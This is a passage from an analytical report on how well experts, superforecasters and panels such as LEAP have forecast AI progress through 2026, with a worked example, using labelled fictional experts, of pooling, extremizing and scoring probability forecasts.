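| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. But they were forecasting only about a year ahead and had already seen the language models that surprised the tournament's participants. Over the 18 months to October 2026, Todd found that superforecasters underestimated AI most and AI experts less, as in the tournament.

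To learn who is calibrated, a panel needs to ask many questions whose outcomes have different causes, and score each type of forecaster separately. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets in this way on near-term questions. Questions about chips, regulation, hiring and mathematics would give more evidence of calibration than four questions about language models.

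### Questions that resolve in 2030

The next group of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. Among these, the clearest split was over whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this 1 percent and the median AI expert 9 percent. Hadshar reports that only five AI experts answered, so the 9 percent is a single expert's answer. The median among all the tournament's experts who answered was 3 percent.

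| Outcome in 2030 | Superforecasters' log score | AI experts' log score |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI | 4.61 | 2.41 |
| Bostrom does not | 0.01 | 0.09 |

If Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, that outcome will have been nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. If he doesn't, the outcome will have been only 1.09 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the experts'. About 26 independent questions like this one would have to resolve "no" to offset a single "yes", so a "no" in 2030 will do little to settle the disagreement.

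The superforecasters' other answers raise doubts about how firmly they held these views. They gave a 20.5 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that is a cheap and full substitute for human labour or has a comparably large effect. Those two answers may be consistent, because Bostrom might use a looser definition. But in the same survey, their median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year was 3.8 percent by 2070 and 3 percent by 2100, even though any such year before 2070 would also count for 2100. People who are about 97 percent sure may not have a settled opinion about the last few percentage points.

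Forecasters also estimated when a single AI system would meet four criteria: passing a two-hour Turing test against a determined judge, answering questions in many fields, solving programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90 percent range from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. If a system met all four criteria in 2028, the date would fall outside both ranges, while 2032 would fall outside only the superforecasters' range.

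The remaining AI questions for 2030 cover economic measures, including US spending on computer research, the share of US output that comes from software and information services, and the share of people in rich countries who work or are looking for work. These are more closely related to automation than a mathematics contest is, and they add kinds of evidence that the four AI questions lacked. But they usually change slowly, so trend extrapolation may beat the forecasters again, and a forecaster who is right about them may only have assumed that 2030 would look like 2022.

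## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

The tournament's remaining AI questions will not resolve until 2030, but some of the questions the Forecasting Research Institute puts to its expert panel, LEAP, resolve within months. The panel started in June 2025, and the same people receive a new set of questions about once a month. Most of their resolved forecasts about what AI can do were too low.

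### Who answers and how

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys. The 339 experts who completed at least one were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy.

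Experts who accept an invitation to join the panel may think differently from those who ignore it. Eighteen percent of the invited experts worked at leading AI labs, but only 8 percent of those who answered did. The institute weights the answers so that the panel matches the invited group, and this hardly changes the results.

For yes-or-no questions, the panelists give a probability, and the institute reports the median and uses the Brier score. For quantities, they usually give three values, which they think the outcome has a 25, 50 and 75 percent chance of falling below. The score for the lowest value penalizes a forecast that is too high three times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, and the score for the highest value does the reverse. Panelists therefore get their best expected score by giving their true quartiles.

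The three values each panelist gives reveal little about near-certain beliefs. The institute fits a curve to them to get a full range of outcomes, but Murphy and colleagues warn that the result is less reliable in the tails. The yes-or-no questions provide the best evidence on forecasts of 90 percent and above.

### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025 the institute asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by the end of 2027, 20 percent by the end of 2030 and 60 percent by the end of 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50 percent, and another quarter gave 10 percent or less. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

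The optimists cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The pessimists cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems in 2000. He said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about them. Many pessimists also argued from the base rate, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

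At a steady rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of another is 9 percent by the end of 2027, 19 percent by 2030 and 46 percent by 2040. The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are almost identical. But that rate describes mathematicians working without AI. A panelist who expected AI to make solutions five times as frequent would have forecast 37 percent by 2027 and 65 percent by 2030.

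Todd, who joined the panel that August, gave a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, which is 93 percent on "no". He later called this forecast "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

On September 8, 2026, about a year after the survey closed, AI solved the first of the problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians set 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, and that the agents proved the equations can break down. OpenAI then published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Writing and checking that version took another 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

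*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a second problem was solved on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. That same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and on November 21 independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had verified it.

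### Two solutions and no "yes" yet

The panel's question resolves "yes" if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that a solution was found by AI, or by people who say that AI substantially helped them. If people found it with AI's help, a majority of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important and probably couldn't have been produced without AI. The question resolves "no" if the institute makes no such report by the deadline.

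The Clay Mathematics Institute has responded to both results, publishing its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) three days after OpenAI's and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) two weeks after the Riemann proof. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute holds that a computer check alone does not satisfy the prize rules, and that mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it.

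Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that a solution must appear in a refereed journal or similar, and at least two years must then pass before the institute considers an award. Grigori Perelman put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

If the Forecasting Research Institute waits for an award, the 2027 question must resolve "no", and even 2030 could be too early. But the question requires a report that someone has found a solution, and the Clay Institute could publish one long before it pays anybody. The wording would then favour "yes". Todd's 7 percent has a log score of 2.66 if the 2027 question resolves "yes" and 0.07 if it resolves "no", so his score depends on whether the Clay Institute publishes such a report in the next year.

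The panel's low forecasts may partly reflect these rules. Suppose a panelist in 2025 saw a 30 percent chance that AI would solve a problem by the end of 2027 and, if it did, a one in three chance that the Clay Institute would report it in time. That panelist should have answered 10 percent, the same as the median expert. LEAP found that many of the low forecasters thought the two-year wait made the dates of 2027 and 2030 almost impossible to meet. Asking separately about a checked proof and about the Clay Institute would have shown how much of the 90 percent on "no" came from doubt about AI.

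Metaculus forecasters also gave a low forecast, under different rules. The question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and its proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5 percent chance of this happening before 2030, with a median date of December 2035.

### Five other forecasts

The panel also forecast benchmark scores, and Todd has compared several of its forecasts with results up to October 2026.

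| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Median expert: 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes with 80 percent success | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |
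| Share of US work hours that involve generative AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Every result was above the forecast except on the software tasks, where AI was close to it with more than seven months to go. The forecast was furthest off on FrontierMath, where only 23 percent of the experts had expected AI to score 90 percent or more by the end of 2030.

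Todd says he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026. But the panel's question asked about January 1 of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so his forecast may have been for the start of 2026, when the actual score was 40 percent. If so, he missed by 8 points, much less than the comparison with 94 percent suggests.

One of his explanations is that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is about as large as one from 10 to 20, and he had treated it as more like one from 10 to 12. In log-odds, the three rises are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20. The institute had told panelists that the best FrontierMath score in April 2025 was 19 percent. To reach 75 percent by the end of 2030, the log-odds of the score would have to rise by 0.32 every eight and a half months. They rose by 1.05 in the first eight and a half months and by 3.16 in the next eight or nine.

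The LiveCodeBench Pro result is less reliable than it looks because the set has few problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the hard set had 15 problems, so OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent by solving five. The median expert's forecast of 14 percent for 2026 meant solving about two. Other models had already solved three of the 15 between them, though none had solved more than one. One release could therefore raise the score by 20 points or more, and a good forecast would have allowed for that. Todd reports that AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

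METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the 3.1-hour result three days before the institute closed its survey. The median expert forecast eight months of progress from a starting point of 1.5 hours, and most of that progress occurred in under three weeks.

The work-hours forecast may have been too low mainly because of its starting point. The institute showed panelists a figure of 2 percent, from an early version of the study it uses to resolve the question. A later version puts the November 2024 share at between 1.6 and 6.6 percent, and Murphy and colleagues take the midpoint, 4.1. The forecast of 4 percent was double the figure panelists saw, while the actual share rose by a factor of 1.4, from 4.1 to 5.7 percent. The panelists may therefore have overestimated growth while starting from too low a base.

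After these misses, the panel's views moved only a little. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040. The scale ran from 5 to 10, where 8 is a technology like electricity and 9 is one like agriculture. The experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute also asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it happened, a 50 percent chance that it would come by 2050. Someone who held both views would give a 40 percent chance of agreement by 2050.

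### Where forecasts came close

Forecasters did better on one-year forecasts of benchmarks with a clear trend. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for five benchmarks in 2025 were mostly close to the actual results. The forecasters were 421 readers recruited largely through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. Those who expected this later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

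The same people did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. As with work hours, the survey gave an outdated starting point, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to grow only two- to threefold, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even threefold growth from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

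The experts overestimated how many Americans would name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2 percent when about 0.6 percent did. They gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The experts' average log score on these questions was 0.72, slightly worse than the 0.69 they would have received for answering 50 percent to each. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

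Todd had agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and by October 2026 it had not. The panel's median expert expects white-collar jobs to grow by 2 percent from January 2025 to the end of 2030, compared with 6.8 percent if the recent trend continued. The institute didn't ask the experts how much of the difference they attribute to AI.

### Capability and economic questions

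These results suggest that capability forecasts tend to be too low and economic forecasts too high. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, has made a version of this claim, saying that AI models become impressive as fast as the optimists expect but useful only as fast as the sceptics expect. Epoch AI thinks its survey largely supports this, except for the revenue forecasts, which were far too low.

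Forecast accuracy seems to have depended on how quickly an outcome responds to better models, rather than on whether the outcome is economic. Benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue respond quickly, and forecasts of both were usually too low. Forecasters underestimated revenue for both 2025 and 2026. GDP and total employment depend on millions of firms changing how they work, and forecasts of little change were right. Public concern also stayed low, although forecasters had expected it to rise.

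The evidence on GDP and employment is also weaker than the evidence on benchmarks. Assuming no change gave the same answer, so the result does little to show that the forecasters understood how AI affects the economy. It doesn't yet test forecasts of large effects in the 2030s.

An organiser should still correct forecasts on the two kinds of question separately. Suppose the organiser estimates from the panel's benchmark misses that forecasts need the +1.10 shift in log-odds from the recalibration example, and applies it to every question. In late 2025 the panel's median forecaster gave a 5 percent chance that at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2027. The correction would raise that to 13.6 percent. If 5 percent was right, this would worsen the expected log score by 0.04, about a fifth of the expected score of an accurate forecast.

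Questions about AI automation fall between the two kinds. Whether an AI system can do a bookkeeper's tasks is close to a benchmark question, and whether firms will employ fewer bookkeepers by 2030 is close to the employment question. A 95 percent "no" to the first should be corrected more than a 95 percent "no" to the second.

### An error that the whole panel shares

Pooling works because individual errors partly cancel. To allow for errors that don't cancel, the model behind the extremized log-odds pool needs one more term:

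Yᵢ = bX + s + eᵢ

As before, bX is the part of the group's evidence that people express, and eᵢ is the panelist's own error. The new term, s, is an error that everyone shares. For example, all the panelists may have based their forecasts for the next five years on the solution rate of the last 25.

Averaging the log-odds of n panelists shrinks their individual errors towards zero as n grows, but leaves the shared error s unchanged. Taking the median doesn't remove s either. Extremizing by a factor d multiplies every term by d, including s. If d equals 1/b, the result is X + ds plus a small remainder, so when b is 1/2, extremizing by 2 recovers all the evidence but doubles the shared error.

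Doubling the log-odds of Todd's 93 percent "no" forecast raises it to 99.4 percent. If the question resolves "yes", the log score penalty rises from 2.66 to 5.18. The table shows the same calculations for the panel's medians.

| Forecast of "yes" | Log score if "yes" | After doubling the log-odds | Log score if "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% by 2027 (Todd) | 2.66 | 0.6% | 5.18 |
| 10% by 2027 (median expert) | 2.30 | 1.2% | 4.41 |
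| 20% by 2030 (median expert) | 1.61 | 5.9% | 2.83 |
| 60% by 2040 (median expert) | 0.51 | 69.2% | 0.37 |

Extremizing improves only the forecast for 2040, which was already above 50 percent. For Todd's forecast, doubling the log odds lowers the log score by 0.07 if the answer is "no" and raises it by 2.52 if the answer is "yes". It therefore improves the average score only if events that forecasters put at 7 percent happen less than about one time in 39. It would also change the support company's decision, because the company's threshold for insuring is 5 percent and doubling moves the forecast from 7 percent to 0.6 percent.

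Giving more weight to public forecasters with better records would have pushed the pooled forecast on the Millennium question further from what happened. Murphy and colleagues compared the institute's earlier scores for these forecasters with their new forecasts, and found that those with worse records expected faster progress, though the correlation was weak.

Experience with other kinds of question may not help much on unprecedented ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster said that the Millennium question hadn't felt harder to forecast than others, and that only accuracy shows whether a question is hard. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises the same problem for AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. How fast their advantage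 fades on other kinds of question is still unknown.

### How many independent forecasters the panel is worth

The panel's data can show whether experts allow for a shared error. Murphy and colleagues attribute 49 percent of the total variation in the forecasts of quantities to experts' uncertainty about their own answers and 51 percent to disagreement between experts.

For any set of estimates, the average squared error of the individual estimates equals their variance plus the squared error of their mean. Suppose three experts forecast 10, 20 and 30, and the result is 40. Their squared errors are 900, 400 and 100, which average 467. The variance of their forecasts is 67 and the squared error of the mean is 400, which also add up to 467.

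The experts' average stated variance makes up 49 percent of the panel's total variation, and their disagreement makes up the other 51 percent. An expert's stated variance is the squared error that the expert expects. Even if the panel's mean were exactly right on every question, the experts' average squared error would equal their disagreement, which is slightly more than they expected. Any error in the mean would add to that, so their stated uncertainty did not allow for a shared error.

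The split is 41 to 59 for the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2027, so the experts' ranges were clearly too narrow. The figures are approximate because they depend on the fitted curves, and some of the disagreement comes from people reading a question differently. The institute dropped one question about AI in schools because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

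The split can't show how large the shared error is. If ρ is the shared part of each expert's error variance, the mean of n experts is as accurate as the mean of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

experts whose errors are independent.

| Shared part of the error variance (ρ) | What 339 experts are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 339 independent experts |
| 10% | 9.7 |
| 25% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 |

The FrontierMath forecast gives a rough estimate of ρ for a question the panel forecast badly. The middle half of the experts expected a score between 60 and about 90 percent by the end of 2030, which implies a variance of about 1.8 in log-odds. The score is already 94 percent and may still rise, so the median expert has missed by at least 1.65 in log-odds, or 2.7 when squared. Shared error is then about 60 percent of the total, and the whole panel is worth fewer than two independent experts. This is an extreme case, chosen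 because the forecast failed. The same calculation gives almost no shared error for the 2025 FrontierMath question, where Epoch AI's respondents came within a point of the result.

If ρ is 50 percent, tripling the panel to about 1,000 experts would add almost nothing. Recruiting from other professions doesn't seem to help either. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts, and superforecasters mostly agreed with these groups.

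Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, while almost everyone else underestimated the pace of progress. Reading the leaders' six-month predictions as predictions for six to 18 months would have worked well. They know about unreleased models, but they also benefit from optimism, and their record covers only 18 months of unusually fast progress. An organiser could collect their forecasts as a separate group, score them on the same questions, and give them weight in the pool only as that record grows.

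## A worked panel on one AI automation question

How an organiser words a question, and then pools and scores the answers, can matter as much as what the experts believe. In this example, five fictional experts estimate the chance that generative AI will assist more than 10 percent of US work hours by the end of 2030, a question that a real survey would settle. Their answers are 90, 95, 97, 99 and 99.9 percent.

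### The data source and the rules

Surveys of AI use measure different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that about 18 percent of US firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, and that about 41 percent of people were using generative AI for work that November. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming instead estimate the share of hours, using a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes their results on its data site, FRED.

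In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers who used generative AI in the past week how many days they used it and whether, on those days, they actively used it for less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. These answers set a lowest and a highest possible number of assisted hours, and the economists publish the midpoint. Someone who works 40 hours over five days and uses AI for 15 minutes to an hour every day has between 1.25 and 5 assisted hours. The midpoint is 3.1 hours, or 7.8 percent of that person's week.

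The question could then read: "Will generative AI assist more than 10 percent of US work hours at the end of 2030?" These rules would settle it:

1. The organiser uses the series "Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted: Employed Adults" (RPSGENAIASSISTWRKHRSALL).
2. The result is the mean of the figures for the third and fourth quarters of 2030, unrounded, as they stand on June 30, 2031. Later revisions don't count.
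3. If the economists change their method, the organiser uses figures on the old method if they publish them, and otherwise the new ones.
4. If the series has ended, three labour economists from outside the panel choose the most similar national survey of workers. If they find none, the organiser cancels the question and scores nobody.

LEAP asked a similar question, and Murphy and colleagues print its rules. Those rules also allow a substitute study, but if none exists, the panel itself estimates the current figure. Experts would then be forecasting their colleagues' guesses, which caused trouble with LEAP's scenario question.

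Naming the exact series and a cut-off date also lets panelists start from the same number. LEAP's form gave both an outdated baseline of 2 percent and a range of 1.3 to 5.4 percent, so one careful panelist could have started from 2 percent and another from the range's midpoint of 3.4 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Real-Time Population Survey* page lists the release dates of each series, so an organiser can look up what the figure was on a given day.

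Averaging two quarters helps keep one odd result from deciding the question. The survey's figures for small groups vary a lot from quarter to quarter. Among scientists, the assisted share was 6.1 percent in the last quarter of 2025, 12.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 10.1 percent in the second. The national figure comes from a much larger sample and should be steadier, but noise could still decide the outcome if the true share is close to 10 percent.

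The survey also measures assistance, not automation. An AI agent that works unattended overnight adds no assisted hours, and a job that AI takes over completely drops out of the total. The share could therefore stall while automation speeds up, so an expert who is 99.9 percent sure about AI should be less sure about this series.

### How safe is 10 percent?

The national figure rose 2.2 percentage points in six quarters, from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work*. If it keeps rising by the same number of points each quarter, it will reach about 13 percent at the end of 2030, or about 23 percent if it keeps rising by the same percentage.

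Both paths end above 10 percent, but the first does so by a small margin. The share needs to gain 3.7 points in the remaining 18 quarters, and it would fall short if growth slowed to less than 56 percent of its recent pace. An expert who says 99.9 percent is assigning a probability of one in 1,000 to a slowdown that large or a survey change with the same effect.

Another way to judge the 10 percent threshold is to look at how many workers use AI and for what share of their hours. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week. AI assisted 6.3 percent of all work hours, so users were getting help for roughly 16 percent of their hours. At that intensity, about 62 percent of workers would have to use AI each week to reach the threshold. If no more workers took it up, current users would have to raise their share of assisted hours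 from 16 to about 26 percent.

On Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet with play money, the question *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030* showed about an 85 percent chance of a share above 10 percent. A small play-money market is weak evidence, but every expert on the fictional panel gave a higher probability.

### Two harder thresholds

The organiser learns little from a "yes" when all five answers are between 90 and 99.9 percent, so it helps to ask about higher shares of AI-assisted work hours as well. LEAP's results suggest which shares to use. According to Manifold, the median LEAP expert expected 18 percent of work hours in 2030 to be AI-assisted, and a quarter expected more than 30 percent. A typical LEAP expert would therefore have put the chance of exceeding 18 percent near one half, and most would have put the chance of exceeding 30 percent below one half.

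The answers below are fictional too.

| Chance of more than 10% | Chance of more than 18% | Chance of more than 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 15% |
| 95% | 55% | 20% |
| 97% | 70% | 35% |
| 99% | 65% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 60% |

The expert who gave 99 percent is more confident than the one who gave 97 percent that the share will pass 10 percent, but less confident that it will pass 18 or 30 percent. These answers are consistent because the first expert expects a middling result and gives a narrow range around it, which the first column alone doesn't show.

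The higher thresholds also give stronger evidence about which expert is right. If the share passes 10 percent, that outcome was only 1.11 times as likely under the last expert's forecast as under the first's. If it passes 18 percent, the ratio is 1.8. If it doesn't pass 18 percent, that outcome was five times as likely under the first expert's forecast as under the last's.

The choice of pooling method also matters less at these thresholds. For a share above 18 percent, the average of probabilities is 66 percent and the log-odds pool is 68 percent. For a share above 30 percent, they are 31 and 29 percent. Few decisions would depend on a two-point difference at these probabilities.

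### Five pooled forecasts

At the 10 percent threshold the pools differ far more. The experts' log-odds are 2.20, 2.94, 3.48, 4.60 and 6.91, and their mean is 4.02, which gives odds of 56 to 1. Extremizing multiplies 4.02 by the factor d and converts the product back into a probability.

| Pool | Forecast | Chance of failure | Chance of failure as 1 in N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.962 | 3.8% | 1 in 26 |
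| Median | 0.970 | 3.0% | 1 in 33 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.982 | 1.8% | 1 in 57 |
| Log-odds pool, extremized by 1.5 | 0.9976 | 0.24% | 1 in 419 |
| Log-odds pool, extremized by 2.5 | 0.99996 | 0.004% | 1 in 23,000 |

The five forecasts range from 96 to 100 percent when rounded to whole percentages, but the chance of failure is almost 900 times as high in the top row as in the bottom row.

Suppose a training company plans to build courses for office workers who use AI. It would lose $4 million if the share stayed at 10 percent or below, and it can insure against that loss for $100,000. The insurance is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 2.5 percent. The company should buy it if the organiser reports the average or the median, but not if the organiser reports any of the other three pooled forecasts.

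With an extremizing factor of 2.5, the pooled odds are more than 20 times those of the most confident expert, even though the experts can all look up the same quarterly series and probably get most of their confidence from its upward trend.

### What one expert can do

The log-odds pool is high largely because of the fifth expert's answer. If that expert says 99 percent instead of 99.9, the log-odds pool falls from 0.982 to 0.972, while the average falls only from 0.962 to 0.960. The table shows the chance of failure for three possible answers from the fifth expert.

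| Fifth expert says | Average | Median | Log-odds pool | Extremized by 1.5 | Extremized by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 0.48% | 0.014% |
| 99.9% | 3.8% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 0.24% | 0.004% |
| 99.99% | 3.8% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 0.12% | 0.001% |

Each extra nine in the fifth expert's forecast multiplies that expert's odds by about 10, which adds about 2.30 to the log-odds. The mean log-odds of the five experts rises by a fifth of that, 0.46, so the pooled odds grow by a factor of about 1.6, or about 3.2 after extremizing by 2.5. If the organiser reported the log-odds pool, the training company would buy insurance when the fifth expert said 99 percent but not 99.9 percent.

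The average depends most on a different expert, the one at 90 percent. The five chances of failure are 10, 5, 3, 1 and 0.1 percent, so that expert supplies more than half of the 3.8 percent average. If that expert said 80 percent instead, the average chance of failure would rise to 5.8 percent, and the log-odds pool's would rise from 1.8 to 2.1 percent.

The average mostly reflects the biggest doubter's forecast, while the log-odds pool is influenced more by the most certain expert's. It makes sense for the organiser to ask both experts for their reasons before choosing a method. The log-odds pool is the better choice if the expert at 99.9 percent has seen early data from the economists, but the median is safer if that expert just finds it hard to imagine AI use slowing down.

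### Starting from a base rate

The extremized forecasts above start from 50 percent, which nobody would have given for this question. Applying the factor of 1.5 to the distance from a base rate instead, as Sevilla's best rule on Metaculus does, gives very different results.

| Base rate | Forecast after extremizing by 1.5 | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.9976 | 0.24% |
| 0.90 | 0.993 | 0.71% |
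| 0.982 | 0.982 | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.977 | 2.3% |

With a base rate of 90 percent, the log-odds are 2.20 + 1.5 × (4.02 − 2.20), or 4.94, which gives a forecast of 0.993. With a base rate of 99 percent, they are 4.60 + 1.5 × (4.02 − 4.60), or 3.74, and the forecast is 0.977, below the plain pool.

Raising the base rate from 90 to 99 percent more than triples the chance of failure, so the organiser needs to know which is closer. One way to estimate the base rate is to collect past series on how people took up a new technology, such as email or smartphones at work, and count how often growth in the first year and a half kept up at least 56 percent of its pace over the next four and a half years. If there are few series or they are hard to compare, the organiser can't tell 90 from 99 percent and should report the plain pool.

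### Scores for both outcomes

In 2031 the organiser will score the five pooled forecasts. Lower is better on both scores.

| Pool | Brier score if "yes" | Brier score if "no" | Log score if "yes" | Log score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0015 | 0.925 | 0.039 | 3.26 |
| Median | 0.0009 | 0.941 | 0.030 | 3.51 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.0003 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 4.04 |
| Extremized by 1.5 | 0.000006 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 6.04 |
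| Extremized by 2.5 | 0.000000002 | 1.000 | 0.00004 | 10.06 |

If the answer is "yes", the pools rank in order of confidence, with the most extremized one first, and a "no" reverses the order. The best and worst log scores are 0.04 apart after a "yes" and 6.8 apart after a "no". The most likely outcome, a "yes", would therefore make extremizing look slightly better but give almost no evidence that it was.

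What the organiser can compare in advance is the expected log score, which depends on the true chance of failure.

| True chance of failure | Average | Median | Log-odds pool | Extremized by 1.5 | Extremized by 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.101 |
| 3% | 0.136 | 0.135 | 0.138 | 0.183 | 0.302 |
| 5% | 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.219 | 0.304 | 0.503 |

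The average, the median and the plain log-odds pool stay close together in every row. Extremizing by 2.5 is never the best choice, and at a 5 percent chance of failure its expected score is more than twice that of the average.

### When extremizing by 2.5 pays

The exact point at which extremizing starts to help follows from the two outcomes. Let q be the true chance of failure. If the share passes 10 percent, extremizing by 2.5 lowers the log score from 0.01773 to 0.00004, a saving of 0.0177. If it doesn't, extremizing raises the score from 4.04 to 10.06, a cost of 6.02. Extremizing has the better expected score if

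(1 − q) × 0.0177 > q × 6.02

which means that q must be below 0.0177/(0.0177 + 6.02), or 0.29 percent. That is one failure in about 340 questions like this one.

Extremizing lowers the log-score penalty if the event happens and raises it if the event doesn't. The reduction and the increase always add up to (d − 1)M, the amount that extremizing adds to the log-odds, which here is 1.5 × 4.02, or 6.04. An organiser can therefore find the break-even chance of failure for any panel by dividing the reduction by that amount. With d = 1.5, the reduction is 0.0153 and the amount added is 2.01, so the break-even chance is 0.76 percent, or about one in 130.

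The plain pool's chance of failure is 1.8 percent. To justify the factor of 2.5, the organiser has to believe that the five experts, as a group, overstate the chance of failure sixfold. Such large underconfidence would be unusual this close to certainty, where the tournament volunteers were overconfident. LEAP's experts did forecast too low a share of assisted hours for 2025, but the outdated baseline may explain that, so their miss is weak evidence of how sure this panel should be.

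The Brier score penalizes overconfidence less than the log score does. Its expected value is lowest for whichever forecast is closer to the truth, so extremizing by 2.5 breaks even when the true chance of failure is halfway between the pool's 1.76 percent and the extremized 0.004 percent. That is 0.88 percent, three times as high as under the log score. If the true chance were 0.6 percent, extremizing by 2.5 would give a better expected Brier score than leaving the pool alone, but a worse expected log score.

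### An answer of 100 percent

Suppose the fifth expert writes 100 percent. The odds are then 1 divided by 0, so the log-odds are infinite. The panel's mean log-odds are infinite too, and the pool is 100 percent even if another expert writes 5 percent. If another expert writes 0 percent, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Tammet and colleagues point out that when software returns 50 percent in this case, the number comes from a convention, not from the pooling rule.

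The organiser has to replace the 100 with another number, and the pooled forecast depends on which one. The pool's chance of failure is 2.8 percent if the replacement is 99 percent, 1.8 percent if it is 99.9, 1.1 percent if it is 99.99, and 0.45 percent if it is 99.9999. The expert chose none of these numbers, so the sixfold difference between the highest and lowest results comes entirely from the organiser's choice.

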